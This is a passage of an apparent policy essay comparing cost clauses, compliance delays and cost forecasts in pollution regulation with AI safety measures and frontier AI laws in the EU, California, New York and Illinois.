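EPA then repealed the 2024 limits altogether. According to the National Law Review's *EPA Repeals the 2024 Updates to the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2026), the repeal of 24 February 2026 returned power stations to the 2012 standards. EPA had based those on the section 112(d) floor. The administration could therefore reverse the later tightening, but the older limits remained in force.

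### Postponement

A company that gets five more years to comply saves money even if it eventually complies. Suppose a power station must install a $100 million treatment system, and the owner can earn 7 percent a year on its money. Setting aside about $71 million today would pay for the same system in five years, so the delay is worth about $29 million. If the station closes or a new government repeals the rule before the owner has to install the system, the owner saves the whole $100 million.

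The limits on scrubber wastewater from coal stations show how such delays can accumulate.

| EPA rule | What the general limit required | Latest date to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Chemical and biological treatment | End of 2023 |
| 2020 | A revised form of the same treatment | End of 2025 |
| 2024 | No discharge | End of 2029 |
| 2025 | No discharge | End of 2034 |

Stations generally still had to meet the 2020 limits from the end of 2025, rather than waiting until 2034, although EPA has created a way to extend the 2025 date for individual sites. In 2017 the agency had also postponed the earliest compliance date from November 2018 to November 2020. The Fifth Circuit upheld that delay in *Clean Water Action v. EPA* (2019) as a narrow change while EPA reconsidered the limits, four months after striking down the standard based on ponds.

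EPA gave three main reasons for the 2025 extension. Equipment and skilled labour were scarce, so stations could not all install the technology by 2029. Companies that had just paid for the 2020 treatment needed more time to recover that cost before spending again, and the delay would also soften the effect on customers' bills. Finally, demand for electricity was rising so fast, partly because of data centres, that stations due to close might have to stay open. One company, PPL, expected its customers' annual demand to grow by almost 47 percent between 2025 and 2032.

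The second reason is in effect a cost argument. EPA kept its 2024 choice of zero discharge as the best available technology, so its official position was still that the industry could afford it, but it moved the deadline. The delay also sets an awkward precedent, because complying with one rule becomes a reason to delay the next. Critics disputed the first reason too, saying EPA had only anecdotal evidence of supply problems. An equipment vendor suggested letting some stations comply early and share what they learned with the others, but EPA did not adopt the idea.

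Postponing a deadline is more valuable to a company that can also use an exemption. The 2020 rule allowed stations that promised to stop burning coal by 2028 to keep using ponds. Southern Company gave notice that it would use this exemption for 12 units. By the time of the 2025 rule, two had retired, regulators had refused permission to retire two more, and others had changed fuel or planned to. The rest had switched out of the exemption to keep running. The 2024 rule offered similar treatment to stations that would stop burning coal by 2034. Under the 2025 changes, owners have until the end of 2031 to give notice, and they can move in and out of the exemption until the end of 2034.

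That flexibility is reasonable for an owner who honestly intends to close a station and then learns that the grid needs it, but an owner with no firm plans can use it too. *EPA Finalizes Steam ELG Deadline Extension Rule, Issues No Action Assurance Memo*, from APPA, a trade association of public utilities, reports that EPA also issued a "no action assurance", a promise not to enforce certain requirements for the time being.

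JD Supra's *The Trump Administration's EPA* estimates that the delay adds roughly 660 million pounds of pollutants a year. That matches what EPA expected the 2024 rule to remove once every station complied, but some stations would have complied late or closed anyway, so the figure is better read as an upper estimate. Environmental groups have challenged the extension, and a judicial panel sent their cases to the Second Circuit in February 2026, according to Harvard EELP's *Power Plant Effluent Limits*.

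Congress can limit this kind of delay by setting a maximum compliance period in the statute. The Clean Water Act's final deadline for the stricter standard was March 1989, so it does not limit delays to rules that EPA wrote decades later. Under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, existing plants must meet toxic air pollution standards "as expeditiously as practicable", and at most three years after a standard takes effect. In 2025 EPA postponed several limits for steel mills from 2025 and 2026 to April 2027, three years after it had issued them and the latest date the Act allowed.

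The D.C. Circuit upheld that postponement in July 2026. Rao distinguished it from an earlier case in which EPA had delayed a rule by 20 months just to reconsider it, for which the Act allows only three months. This time EPA had found specific technical problems. For example, it had based a limit on visible smoke from furnace valves on data from openings planned at least two hours ahead, but the limit also applied to openings with little or no warning. It had also used incomplete data from one of the best-performing mills. These are good reasons for more time. But an agency that wants to help an industry can probably find a technical problem in most complicated rules, so the three-year maximum may protect the public more than the duty to give reasons does.

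### Burden of proof, publicity and expiry

| Device | Who has to show what | How public it is | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 112(d) floor | EPA shows what the best plants achieve, and a plant cannot plead cost | National rule, open to comment and lawsuits | No end date |
| Outdated "best" technology | EPA must justify its choice, but challengers have to find the flaw | National rule, with the weakness in technical detail | When EPA next revises the rule |
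| European derogation | An assessment must show disproportionate cost at one plant | Published reasons and public comment | Review within four years, but no automatic end |
| Presidential exemption | The President finds that technology is unavailable and national security is at stake | Public proclamation | After two years, unless renewed |
| Later deadline | The agency shows that the old date is impracticable, and no single plant has to prove anything | National rule, usually with public comment | On the new date, unless the agency moves it again |

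A derogation is the most demanding option for an individual company, because someone has to document why its plant differs from the others. A later deadline is the least demanding, since it covers companies that could have complied on time along with those that couldn't, and none of them has to disclose its finances. Cominco, which refused to hand over its accounts for the Red Dog mine, would not have needed to do so to benefit from a deadline extension.

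Publishing these decisions helps only if someone is ready to challenge them. All of them were public, yet environmental groups needed more than three years to overturn the 2015 pond rule and even longer to end the Bulgarian derogation. In both cases the weaker limits applied during the litigation. A review date also depends on someone acting if the exemption continues by default, because an overworked or sympathetic official can leave it in place. The presidential exemption is lax in other ways, but it lapses unless the President renews it.

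Delays matter even more for AI. A coal station runs for decades, so a postponed limit will usually apply to it eventually. A frontier developer may replace a model within a year or two, so a delay of that length could exempt the model for its whole commercial life.

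## How far cost estimates can be trusted: pollution controls and AI safety measures

When a law allows cost as a reason not to require a safety measure, officials have to estimate that cost, usually before anyone has installed the measure. American regulators have made such estimates since the early 1970s, so researchers have been able to compare them with what companies actually spent. The estimates were too high more often than too low. But lower spending doesn't always mean that compliance cost less than expected, because some companies saved money by not doing what the rule required.

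### Forecasts and what companies later spent

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compares cost forecasts with later findings for 28 rules, mostly American environmental and workplace rules. Regulators are commonly believed to overestimate costs, and they did overestimate the total cost of 14 of the rules, half the sample. They underestimated the cost of only 3, and the other 11 forecasts were either about right or impossible to judge.

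An earlier version of the study, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), covers 25 rules and assesses the cost forecast for each. It generally counts a forecast as accurate if the actual cost was within 25 percent of it. There is reason for some caution about the finding that EPA does not systematically understate costs, because EPA paid for part of the work and one of the three researchers was on leave from a senior post there. However, most of the actual-cost figures came from academics and other independent analysts.

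| Rule and date of forecast | Forecast of total cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride in workplaces, 1974 | Too high | Direct costs were 20 to 25 percent of the forecast, partly because of a new production process |
| Coke ovens, 1975 | Too high | Companies did not fully comply |
| Cotton dust, 1976 | Too high | Textile mills modernised to meet foreign competition, and the rule affected fewer workers than expected |
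| Lead in workplaces, 1978 | Too high | Employers relied on hygiene and protective gear instead of cleaning the air |
| Ban on the pesticide aldicarb, 1988 | Too low | The substitutes worked far less well than EPA had predicted |
| Powered work platforms, 1989 | Too low | A construction slump reduced the savings that OSHA expected from the rule |

People who accuse industry of exaggerating the cost of regulation have cases like vinyl chloride in mind. The cotton dust rule is a similar case. Textile manufacturers fought it to the Supreme Court, and the mills then met it partly as a by-product of buying new machinery.

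The lead rule cost less than expected because employers mostly chose hygiene and protective gear, which were cheaper than the engineering controls OSHA had assumed they would use to clean the air. OSHA had also underestimated what those controls would cost per unit of lead removed. In 1994, sixteen years after OSHA issued the limit, workers' exposure to lead was still above it.

When some plants don't comply with a rule, the forecast of its total cost can look too high even if the regulator estimated the equipment's price correctly. Suppose a rule requires 100 plants to install equipment costing $200,000 each, and the regulator forecasts a total of $20 million. If 40 plants ignore the rule, the industry spends only $12 million, and the public gets 60 percent of the expected protection.

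For this reason, Harrington and colleagues also compared the cost per unit of pollution removed. EPA's forecasts of unit cost were too high for three rules and too low for four, and OSHA's were too high for three and too low for two. Neither agency showed a consistent bias on this measure, but state and foreign regulators overestimated unit costs in six of seven cases.

The difference between total and unit cost affects the tests regulators use to decide whether a cost is too high. An affordability test depends on the total, so an inflated total can lead regulators to excuse an industry that could have paid. A cost-benefit test may be less distorted, because a regulator who overestimates how much pollution there is to remove will overestimate both the costs and the benefits.

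Costs came in below forecasts most reliably when companies could choose how to comply. Eight of the 25 rules used market incentives, such as permits that companies can trade, and regulators overestimated the costs of seven of them. The best-known of the eight is the American programme to cut sulphur dioxide under the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. Early industry estimates were as high as $1,500 a ton, but by early 1999 a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. Forecasters had expected scrubbers to remove 80 to 85 percent of the gas and to run about 85 percent of the time. The scrubbers removed around 95 percent and typically ran more than 95 percent of the time. Some of the saving was luck, since railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal easier to get. Economists like to study market-based rules, so these make up a far larger share of the sample than of regulation as a whole, which probably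 makes forecasts look worse than they usually are.

Later reviews support the same general conclusion, and in each of ten surveys of such comparisons, most forecasts were too high. In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) looked for why forecasts were too high in peer-reviewed studies of 13 significant EPA rules. Most of those studies examined how companies had complied, and only some offered evidence on parts of the cost per unit. The 13 rules are also a small sample of those the EPA has written since 1970.

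The average ratio of forecast to actual cost in these surveys can make regulators seem to have overestimated costs even when total spending exceeded the forecasts. For example, regulators might expect two rules to cost $100 million each, but one ends up costing $50 million and the other $200 million. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so the regulators seem to have overestimated by a quarter. But companies spent $250 million in total, $50 million more than forecast.

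Errors in cost estimates matter less when the benefits are much larger than the costs. A European review of the "best available" limits for iron and steel works put their benefits at about ten times their costs. The limits as a whole would still have been worthwhile if they had cost three times the estimate, although an expensive measure among them might have failed a cost-benefit test on its own.

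Even figures for actual spending can leave out large costs. Pollution control can take up managers' time and interrupt production, and companies do not normally record either as a compliance cost. Harrington and colleagues cite a steel industry study that estimated that each dollar of reported spending on pollution control raised total costs by as much as $12. If that were true of the European works, it would eliminate the tenfold margin. But another study, covering 11 industries, put the increase at only 80 cents, which suggests that companies recovered some of the money through savings elsewhere. These estimates are too inconsistent to justify either adding a large allowance for hidden costs or assuming that there are none.

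### Why forecasts run high

Regulators get most of their cost data, directly or indirectly, from the industry they are about to regulate. When EPA was preparing rules for pulp and paper mills, it asked the industry's main trade association for help. EPA also hires contractors to estimate costs, who often turn to former employees of the industry.

This bias can arise even when companies answer honestly. If a regulator asks what it would cost to meet a limit that may never become law, an engineer will probably quote the price of equipment already on the market. Finding a cheaper solution might take months of work on the plant's own process, and few companies will pay for that before they know what the final rule requires.

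Errors that make a rule look too cheap are also more likely to be corrected, because worried companies point them out and nobody has the same reason to complain when a forecast is too high. Between 1972 and 1978, the affected industries wrote most of the comments on EPA's water pollution rules and nearly all the comments on specific costs and limits. Over successive drafts, EPA loosened the limits and raised its cost estimates. OSHA's cost forecast for its formaldehyde rule overlooked an important substitute, and Harrington and colleagues think the agency would probably have corrected the mistake if it had made the rule look too cheap.

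"Best available" standards add their own upward bias to cost forecasts. To show that a limit is achievable, the regulator has to identify a technology that can meet it, and it bases the forecast on that technology. Companies may comply in any way they like, and will use the regulator's choice only if they can find nothing cheaper. The forecast is therefore closer to a maximum than to a best estimate. EPA's water office has deliberately aimed for a maximum, partly because an underestimate could weaken a rule in court. Harrington and colleagues suggest that agencies publish a best estimate beside the maximum, which would cost little and show readers how cautious the maximum is.

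Methods also improve after a rule makes them necessary. In 1986 nobody could produce HFC-134a, a refrigerant that does not destroy the ozone layer, commercially. From 1991 until at least 1997, most new American car air conditioners contained it. Officials expected a limit on the pesticide hexachlorobenzene in cattle to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but the farmers took precautions and lost three.

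Industry can reasonably reply that companies may find cheaper methods only because their protests delay the rule, and that the original estimate might have been about right if regulators had acted at once. The refrigerant case gives this some support, since a 1986 forecast was too high but one from 1988, after two years of intense research on substitutes, was roughly accurate. Delay does not always lead to accurate estimates, however. The American programme for testing vehicle exhausts started well after its 1992 deadline, and EPA had still underestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed, because repairs cleaned up the exhaust much less than expected.

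Governments, by contrast, tend to underestimate the cost of their own construction projects, which are notorious for running over budget. The agency and its contractors both want the project to go ahead, so both gain from a low initial estimate, whereas a company asking for relief from a safety rule gains from a high one.

It is less clear how much higher companies' own forecasts are, because Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson studied only regulators' figures. They do describe a 1980 comparison by the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, in which EPA's forecasts of industries' capital spending on pollution control ranged from 26 percent too low to 156 percent too high. The industries' own overestimates were somewhat larger. In the Red Dog case, Cominco's estimate for its generator was about two and a half times the highest figure that Alaska calculated from the company's own data.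 A cost clause that lets each company apply for relief will mostly rely on companies' own estimates, and it is possible that nobody will check them afterwards.

### Why a company might not want a better control

Suppose a chemical company with ten plants thinks it could develop a filter that stops 99 percent of a leak instead of 95 percent, for $5 million per plant. If it installs the filter at one plant and the regulator notices, the next "best available" limit may require the filter at all ten, for a total of $50 million. The company can avoid this by not disclosing its trial results, or by never starting the project.

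A cost qualifier can strengthen that temptation. As long as no plant uses the filter, the company can argue that it is unproven and probably too expensive. A successful trial refutes both arguments, and under EPA's top-down method for air permits, regulators can also cite it when similar plants make them.

The evidence that companies neglect new methods is stronger than the evidence that they hide them. In *Barriers to Environmental Technology Innovation and Use*, Swift (1998) examined six American industries and drew on the work of a committee that advised EPA. The committee found that companies received no reward for doing better than the minimum and no protection if a new technology failed. A company that tried one could end up with expensive equipment and still break the law, a risk that competitors avoided by using the usual equipment.

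A strict limit can also shut out methods that are still improving, as happened with large bakeries. Baking bread gives off ethanol, which contributes to smog, and EPA required large urban bakeries to remove 80 to 95 percent of it. Only catalytic oxidisers could remove that much. Some newer methods were cheaper and used less energy but fell slightly short of 80 percent, so they could not get permits. Without permits, their makers could not test and improve them in working bakeries.

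The need for multiple approvals seems to have discouraged investment in environmental technology. U.S. venture capital for this technology fell from $200 million in 1990 to $30 million in 1996, although the environmental industry was growing. Financiers told Swift that a new device needed approval from both customers and permit officials, often state by state. The fall may also have had other causes, and none of this shows that any company concealed an invention. Concealment is hard to study because successful cases leave no record.

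Some companies have the opposite incentive. A firm that owns a better method can profit from a rule that forces its competitors to buy it or catch up, so it has a reason to reveal the method rather than hide it. DuPont held patents on several promising substitutes for the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, and Harrington and colleagues suggest that this may explain why it seemed so enlightened about phasing them out.

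### What AI safety measures cost

Among AI safety measures, misuse filters have the clearest cost figures. In early 2025 Anthropic described its first constitutional classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers against written rules about dangerous content. They increased the computing needed to run the main model by 23.7 percent and blocked an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic. A version published in January 2026 increased computing by about 1 percent and blocked 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

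Most of that saving came from giving fewer exchanges a thorough check. The newer system first looks for warning signs in the main model's internal activity, which has to be calculated anyway, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger, more expensive classifier. For a developer that spends $2 billion a year running its models, the extra cost would fall from $474 million to about $20 million.

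A regulator weighing a claim of excessive cost in early 2025 would have had a carefully measured and honestly reported figure that was more than twenty times too high a year later. The drop was larger than in most of the pollution cases, and it happened without a law requiring these particular filters. The percentages understate the fall in cost, because the models themselves also become cheaper to run. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the new model's running cost 40 percent below that of Opus 5, so a filter that uses 1 percent of the computing should also cost less in dollars.

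Filters can also become more burdensome again as models become more dangerous. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company temporarily chose a wider safety margin for the model's cybersecurity filters because of the model's capabilities, while it worked on reducing false alarms. A wider margin also blocks more legitimate security researchers, a burden that computing costs don't include. The early figures for constitutional classifiers mainly concerned chemical and biological weapons, so they do not show what a cybersecurity filter costs.

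Outside testing is harder to price. Anthropic had several external evaluators, including METR and Frontier Design, test Opus 5.5 before release. The cost of such testing includes the evaluators' fees and computing, the developer's staff time, and any delay to the release. Testing may cause no delay if the evaluators work while the developer is still preparing the launch, but if they get the finished model a week before launch and find a serious problem, the delay could cost far more than the test.

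Experts have at least said that tests of this kind are possible. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 specialists about 27 safety measures, including outside audits, information security and the release of powerful models in stages. At least 91 percent considered each measure technically feasible, and the figure for outside audits before release was 98 percent. The survey asked them to assume that the law required the measures and that companies carried them out well, and only about six of the 76 worked in industry. A measure can be feasible and still cost too much, so the survey is useful evidence against a claim that something cannot be done but shows little about its cost.

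The cost of a rule on securing a model's weights depends on what the developer would have spent anyway. The weights of a leading model are among its owner's most valuable assets, so even a developer that cared nothing for public safety would protect them from competitors. Suppose a developer would spend $60 million a year on security without any rule, and a safety rule raises that to $100 million. The rule costs $40 million a year, but a developer that wants relief from it could report the whole $100 million. Pollution regulators have the same problem when they estimate what a factory would have done without a rule.

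The cost of delaying a release is open to even more argument. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos partly because the model could combine software flaws into complete attacks. Anyone pricing that decision would have to estimate what a general release would have earned.

Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in $100 million a month and delays it for three months. It might put the cost at $300 million. But if its customers keep paying $70 million a month for the older model, the loss is $90 million, or less if some of the new sales are only postponed. If a competitor releases a similar model first, wins customers and keeps them, the loss could far exceed $90 million. The regulator can check last month's revenue, but the rest of the estimate depends on the developer's forecasts about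 its own market.

Safety's share of a developer's staff, computing or budget is hard to measure because much of the work has more than one purpose. An engineer who stops a model from deleting a customer's files makes it both safer and easier to sell. A developer has a reason to count the engineer's whole salary as safety spending if it wants to appear careful or to argue that safety costs too much. Two companies could do identical work and report very different shares, so the figure would be of little use to a regulator unless every company had to count the same way.

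### When proofs became cheaper than expected

The sharpest recent fall in the cost of a protective method has been in software security. Programmers normally look for bugs by running a program on many inputs, but this can miss the one input an attacker finds. With formal verification, they write a mathematical proof that the program behaves as specified for every input the proof covers, and a computer checks each step. The method has existed for decades, but few projects could afford it. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. CompCert, a program that translates code into machine instructions, took about three.

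AI systems can now write most of such a proof. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes how frontier models translated all 1,276 statements in a logic textbook from one proof language to another, with the result verified. People spent about two days on the work, compared with an estimated 2.75 years for one person to do it by hand. That is roughly 300 times less human labour, but the comparison leaves out computing costs, and the 2.75-year estimate comes from a company that works on verification.

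In October 2026 the same approach was applied to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a project with Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the researchers automatically turned the libraries' existing tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that the test programs would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes.

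The proofs total about 180 million lines. A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed some 600,000 lines, or more than 30 per instruction, which helps explain why so few people wrote them by hand. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed. One, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text, allowed certain inputs to make the program write past the memory set aside for them.

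An official deciding in 2024 whether such proofs were too expensive for a developer's security software would probably have found that they were, with evidence to support that. Under the European rules for derogations, the authority might not have to reconsider the resulting exemption until 2028. AI progress then made the proofs cheaper. Safety rules had little to do with this, much as foreign competition had led the textile mills to replace their machinery. AI progress also made the proofs more necessary, because attackers can use AI to find and exploit bugs in unverified software.

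OpenNET lists several things the proofs do not cover, including programs that do many things at once and hardware that malfunctions. A developer could use verified software to make its model files harder to steal, but the proofs would not stop a thief who has an employee's password. The proofs also do not show how an AI model will behave, so a developer would still have to pay for testing and misuse filters.

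## Where cost already enters AI safety rules

None of the frontier AI laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois excuses a developer from a safety measure because its cost would be "excessive". In the EU, cost can still be considered under vaguer terms such as "proportionate" and "acceptable". A cost clause would make little difference in the American state laws, because they don't require a developer's safety measures to meet any particular standard. The most explicit language about cost and competition is in the developers' own safety frameworks.

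### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

When European lawmakers drafted Article 9 of the EU AI Act, they argued about how far a company must go to reduce risk. The article covers "high-risk" AI systems, a category defined mostly by use, such as deciding who gets a job, a school place or a public service. A company providing such a system must identify its risks, adopt measures against them and test the result.

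The European Commission's draft of April 2021 required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. The phrase came from European medical device law, where the Commission had insisted that it excluded economic considerations. Fraser and Bello y Villarino noticed that the draft omitted the device regulation's condition that reducing a risk must not worsen the balance between benefits and risks. Read literally, the draft would have made the provider of a hospital triage system keep removing errors even if each correction made the system slower or too expensive for hospitals to buy. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's promise, in the memorandum published with the draft, not to increase the cost of AI products disproportionately.

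The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament both proposed softer wording. The Council wanted Article 9 to cover only the risks "most likely to occur", which would have been a poor rule for rare disasters, and only those that a provider could "reasonably" mitigate through design or technical information. The Parliament wanted providers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", to a level "reasonably judged to be acceptable", and to weigh safety measures against the system's benefits.

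The final article, which the European Commission's *Article 9* reproduces as amended up to July 2026, combines the two. Providers must reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", and any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article covers only risks that providers may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, and their measures should achieve "an appropriate balance". Lawmakers dropped the Council's restriction to the most likely risks. They also dropped the Parliament's proposals to weigh measures explicitly against benefits and to involve outside experts in judging what is acceptable.

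On its own, "technically feasible" is hardly more lenient about cost than "as far as possible". American officials who issue air permits treat a control as technically feasible if spending more money would make it work, and an AI regulator could do the same. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore thought the phrase would need "reading down" in light of the softer words around it. The one advantage they saw was that the Commission had no history of interpreting the phrase literally.

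"Reasonably" may be the most important of those softer words, because it helps determine which risks Article 9 covers. If it covers expense, the article excludes risks that a provider could remove only at enormous cost, and the provider need not show that the remaining danger is acceptable. A narrower reading would exclude only risks that better design or instructions cannot sensibly address, such as those created by a hospital's decision to cut its staff. Courts have had little occasion to choose between these readings, because the amending regulation discussed in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* postponed the dates for the high-risk rules.

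The Act also requires providers to take account of the "state of the art". *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) quotes the definition that the Commission gave to the bodies writing technical standards. Under that definition, the term means what people in the field accept as good practice, which does not necessarily include research "still in an experimental stage". The paper also catalogues safety measures for general-purpose AI and labels some of them experimental, so a provider might decline those measures without having to argue about their cost.

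Article 9 also does not specify how much remaining risk is acceptable. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that engineers in older industries can sometimes look up an approved threshold, but that none exists for frontier AI. They think the decision requires moral as well as technical judgement, and that a company's safety team or managers should not make it alone.

Most of this affects frontier developers only indirectly. A developer that sells its own recruitment system must comply with Article 9 for that system. If another company builds a recruitment system on the developer's model, that company is normally the provider and has the Article 9 duties.

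### European duties for the most capable models

The Act sets separate duties for frontier developers (full text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2024). It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

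Article 55 doesn't mention cost or include a qualifier like "as far as possible", so a developer has to mitigate the risks but cannot tell from the article when it has done enough. Part of the answer is in Article 56, under which codes of practice should set out measures "proportionate to the risks", taking account of how severe and probable those risks are.

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define how much systemic risk they would accept, with a margin for error, and to go ahead with a model only if its risks are within that limit. They must also adopt "appropriate" safety measures.

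Proportionality in the Code is mainly about risk. Developers must examine more dangerous models more closely, and lack of money is not a general excuse, although small companies may comply in simpler ways. But the words "proportionate" and "appropriate" also let a developer argue that a very expensive measure would achieve too little. British safety law requires an employer who makes that argument to prove that the expense is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Code has no comparable requirement, and it lets each developer propose its own criteria for acceptable risk. A developer could choose a lenient criterion to save money and never disclose that reason. The Commission's AI Office receives the developer's framework and can challenge it, but only if it notices the problem.

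The Code calls for a state-of-the-art safety framework and defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. That is considerably more demanding than the Commission's definition for standards, which refers to good practice. If the AI Office enforced it strictly, the Code would come closer than any other AI rule to a "best available" standard. One exemption in the Code resembles the "available" part of such standards. A developer may release its model without qualified outside evaluators if it searched for them early and found none, but not merely because their fees were high.

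Article 55 binds every company that offers such a model in the EU, whether or not it signed the Code. A company that didn't sign has to show in some other adequate way that it complies, and the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code is voluntary, but it gives signatories a recognised way to show compliance. OpenAI, for example, has published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with the Code and with California's law.

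### State laws that require a published plan

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, measures to reduce risk, outside assessment and the security of model weights.

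No item on the list requires the measures to be adequate. A developer must describe how it incorporates the industry's best practices, but the Act doesn't specify how many it must adopt. In effect, each developer can decide when a safety measure costs too much. The Act's wording would allow a developer to publish a framework that rejects any safety measure costing more than 1 percent of its revenue. The developer would then have to follow that framework and avoid misleading statements about it. It could also weaken the framework later, provided it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

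California's legislature did refer to a higher standard in its introductory findings, where it wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. But those words are part of a statement of intent, and the legislature did not repeat them among the duties.

Cost has a more definite effect on which companies the Act covers. The legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", so companies below the $500 million revenue threshold don't have to produce a framework. The young company in the earlier example, with revenue of $250 million, would only have to publish a short report on each new frontier model, even if its model were as dangerous as a larger rival's. The threshold is a crude test of what a company can afford, but it has the advantage that nobody can argue about it case by case, because it depends on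 the previous year's revenue.

Even a developer's duty to follow its own framework may be hard to enforce. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of California's attorney general.

New York almost went further with its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The original version prohibited a developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required safeguards against such a risk. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the lawyer Michael Atleson called that duty "fundamentally different" from having to describe risks.

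In March 2026 Hochul signed amendments that removed the prohibition. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that they also dropped a yearly independent audit and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) copies California's framework duty almost word for word, but adds that developers must describe their approach "in detail". It also repeats California's finding about due care. The amended Act takes effect in January 2027.

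The word "unreasonable" would have been the cost qualifier in New York's law. A court deciding whether a risk was unreasonable would probably have considered how much it would have cost the developer to reduce it and what the public would have lost if the developer had withheld the model. The amendments removed both the qualifier and the duty it limited. This made the law weaker, although a reader looking only for cost qualifiers might think it had become stricter.

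Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law and the first to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

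The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, protects auditors' independence fairly well. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. Auditors must see unredacted documents and report any material deviation from the law's requirements, along with the reason for it. A large developer cannot avoid the audit by showing that it is expensive.

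But the auditors check whether a developer has followed its own framework, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. If the framework allows the developer to skip expensive measures, the auditors could find full compliance. The audit therefore makes a good framework more credible but does not improve a poor one. It could even discourage ambitious promises, because an auditor can catch a company breaking a precise commitment much more easily than a vague one.

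### Reasonable care and *The T.J. Hooper*

American developers are most likely to face a general duty to take adequate precautions under negligence law. A plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. What counts as reasonable depends partly on cost, as in the Hand formula. The Principles of European Tort Law, which legal scholars drafted as a possible common standard, explicitly list "the availability and the costs of precautionary or alternative methods" among the factors that determine the required conduct (quoted in Fraser and Bello y Villarino).

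A developer might defend itself by showing that it did as much as its competitors. The leading American case on that defence is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another barge case decided by Judge Learned Hand. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale struck off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed weather warnings that would have led prudent masters to take shelter. Radios were not yet standard on such tugs.

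Hand held the tugs' owners responsible anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but that an entire industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts ultimately decide what is required. This differs from the European idea of the state of the art as accepted good practice, under which an industry that is slow to improve can keep its own legal standard low.

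Hand also considered cost, observing that a suitable receiver was available at small cost and was reasonably reliable. The owners had omitted a cheap precaution against the loss of a whole cargo, so they would have failed any sensible cost-benefit test. The decision is much less useful for judging a precaution that is expensive or unproven.

Anthropic's newer misuse filters look like those radios because they add little to the cost of running a model. A developer that released a dangerous model without a comparable filter could not safely defend itself by saying that its rivals had none either. A developer that declined to delay a release for six months would have a stronger defence, because the delay might cost billions and nobody could be sure what it would prevent.

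Negligence law is still a weak substitute for a safety rule. Courts usually become involved after the harm occurs, and the victims have to show that the missing measure would have prevented it. That could be difficult if a criminal used several AI models along with ordinary software. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made reasonable care a duty enforceable before any disaster, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

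### The federal proposals

President Trump's executive order on state AI laws tells federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). BATNEEC and similar clauses limit what a firm must spend on a particular protective measure, whereas "minimally burdensome" limits the regulation as a whole, without reference to the harm that the burden might prevent. An official who took the phrase literally could object to a cheap rule because an even cheaper one was possible.

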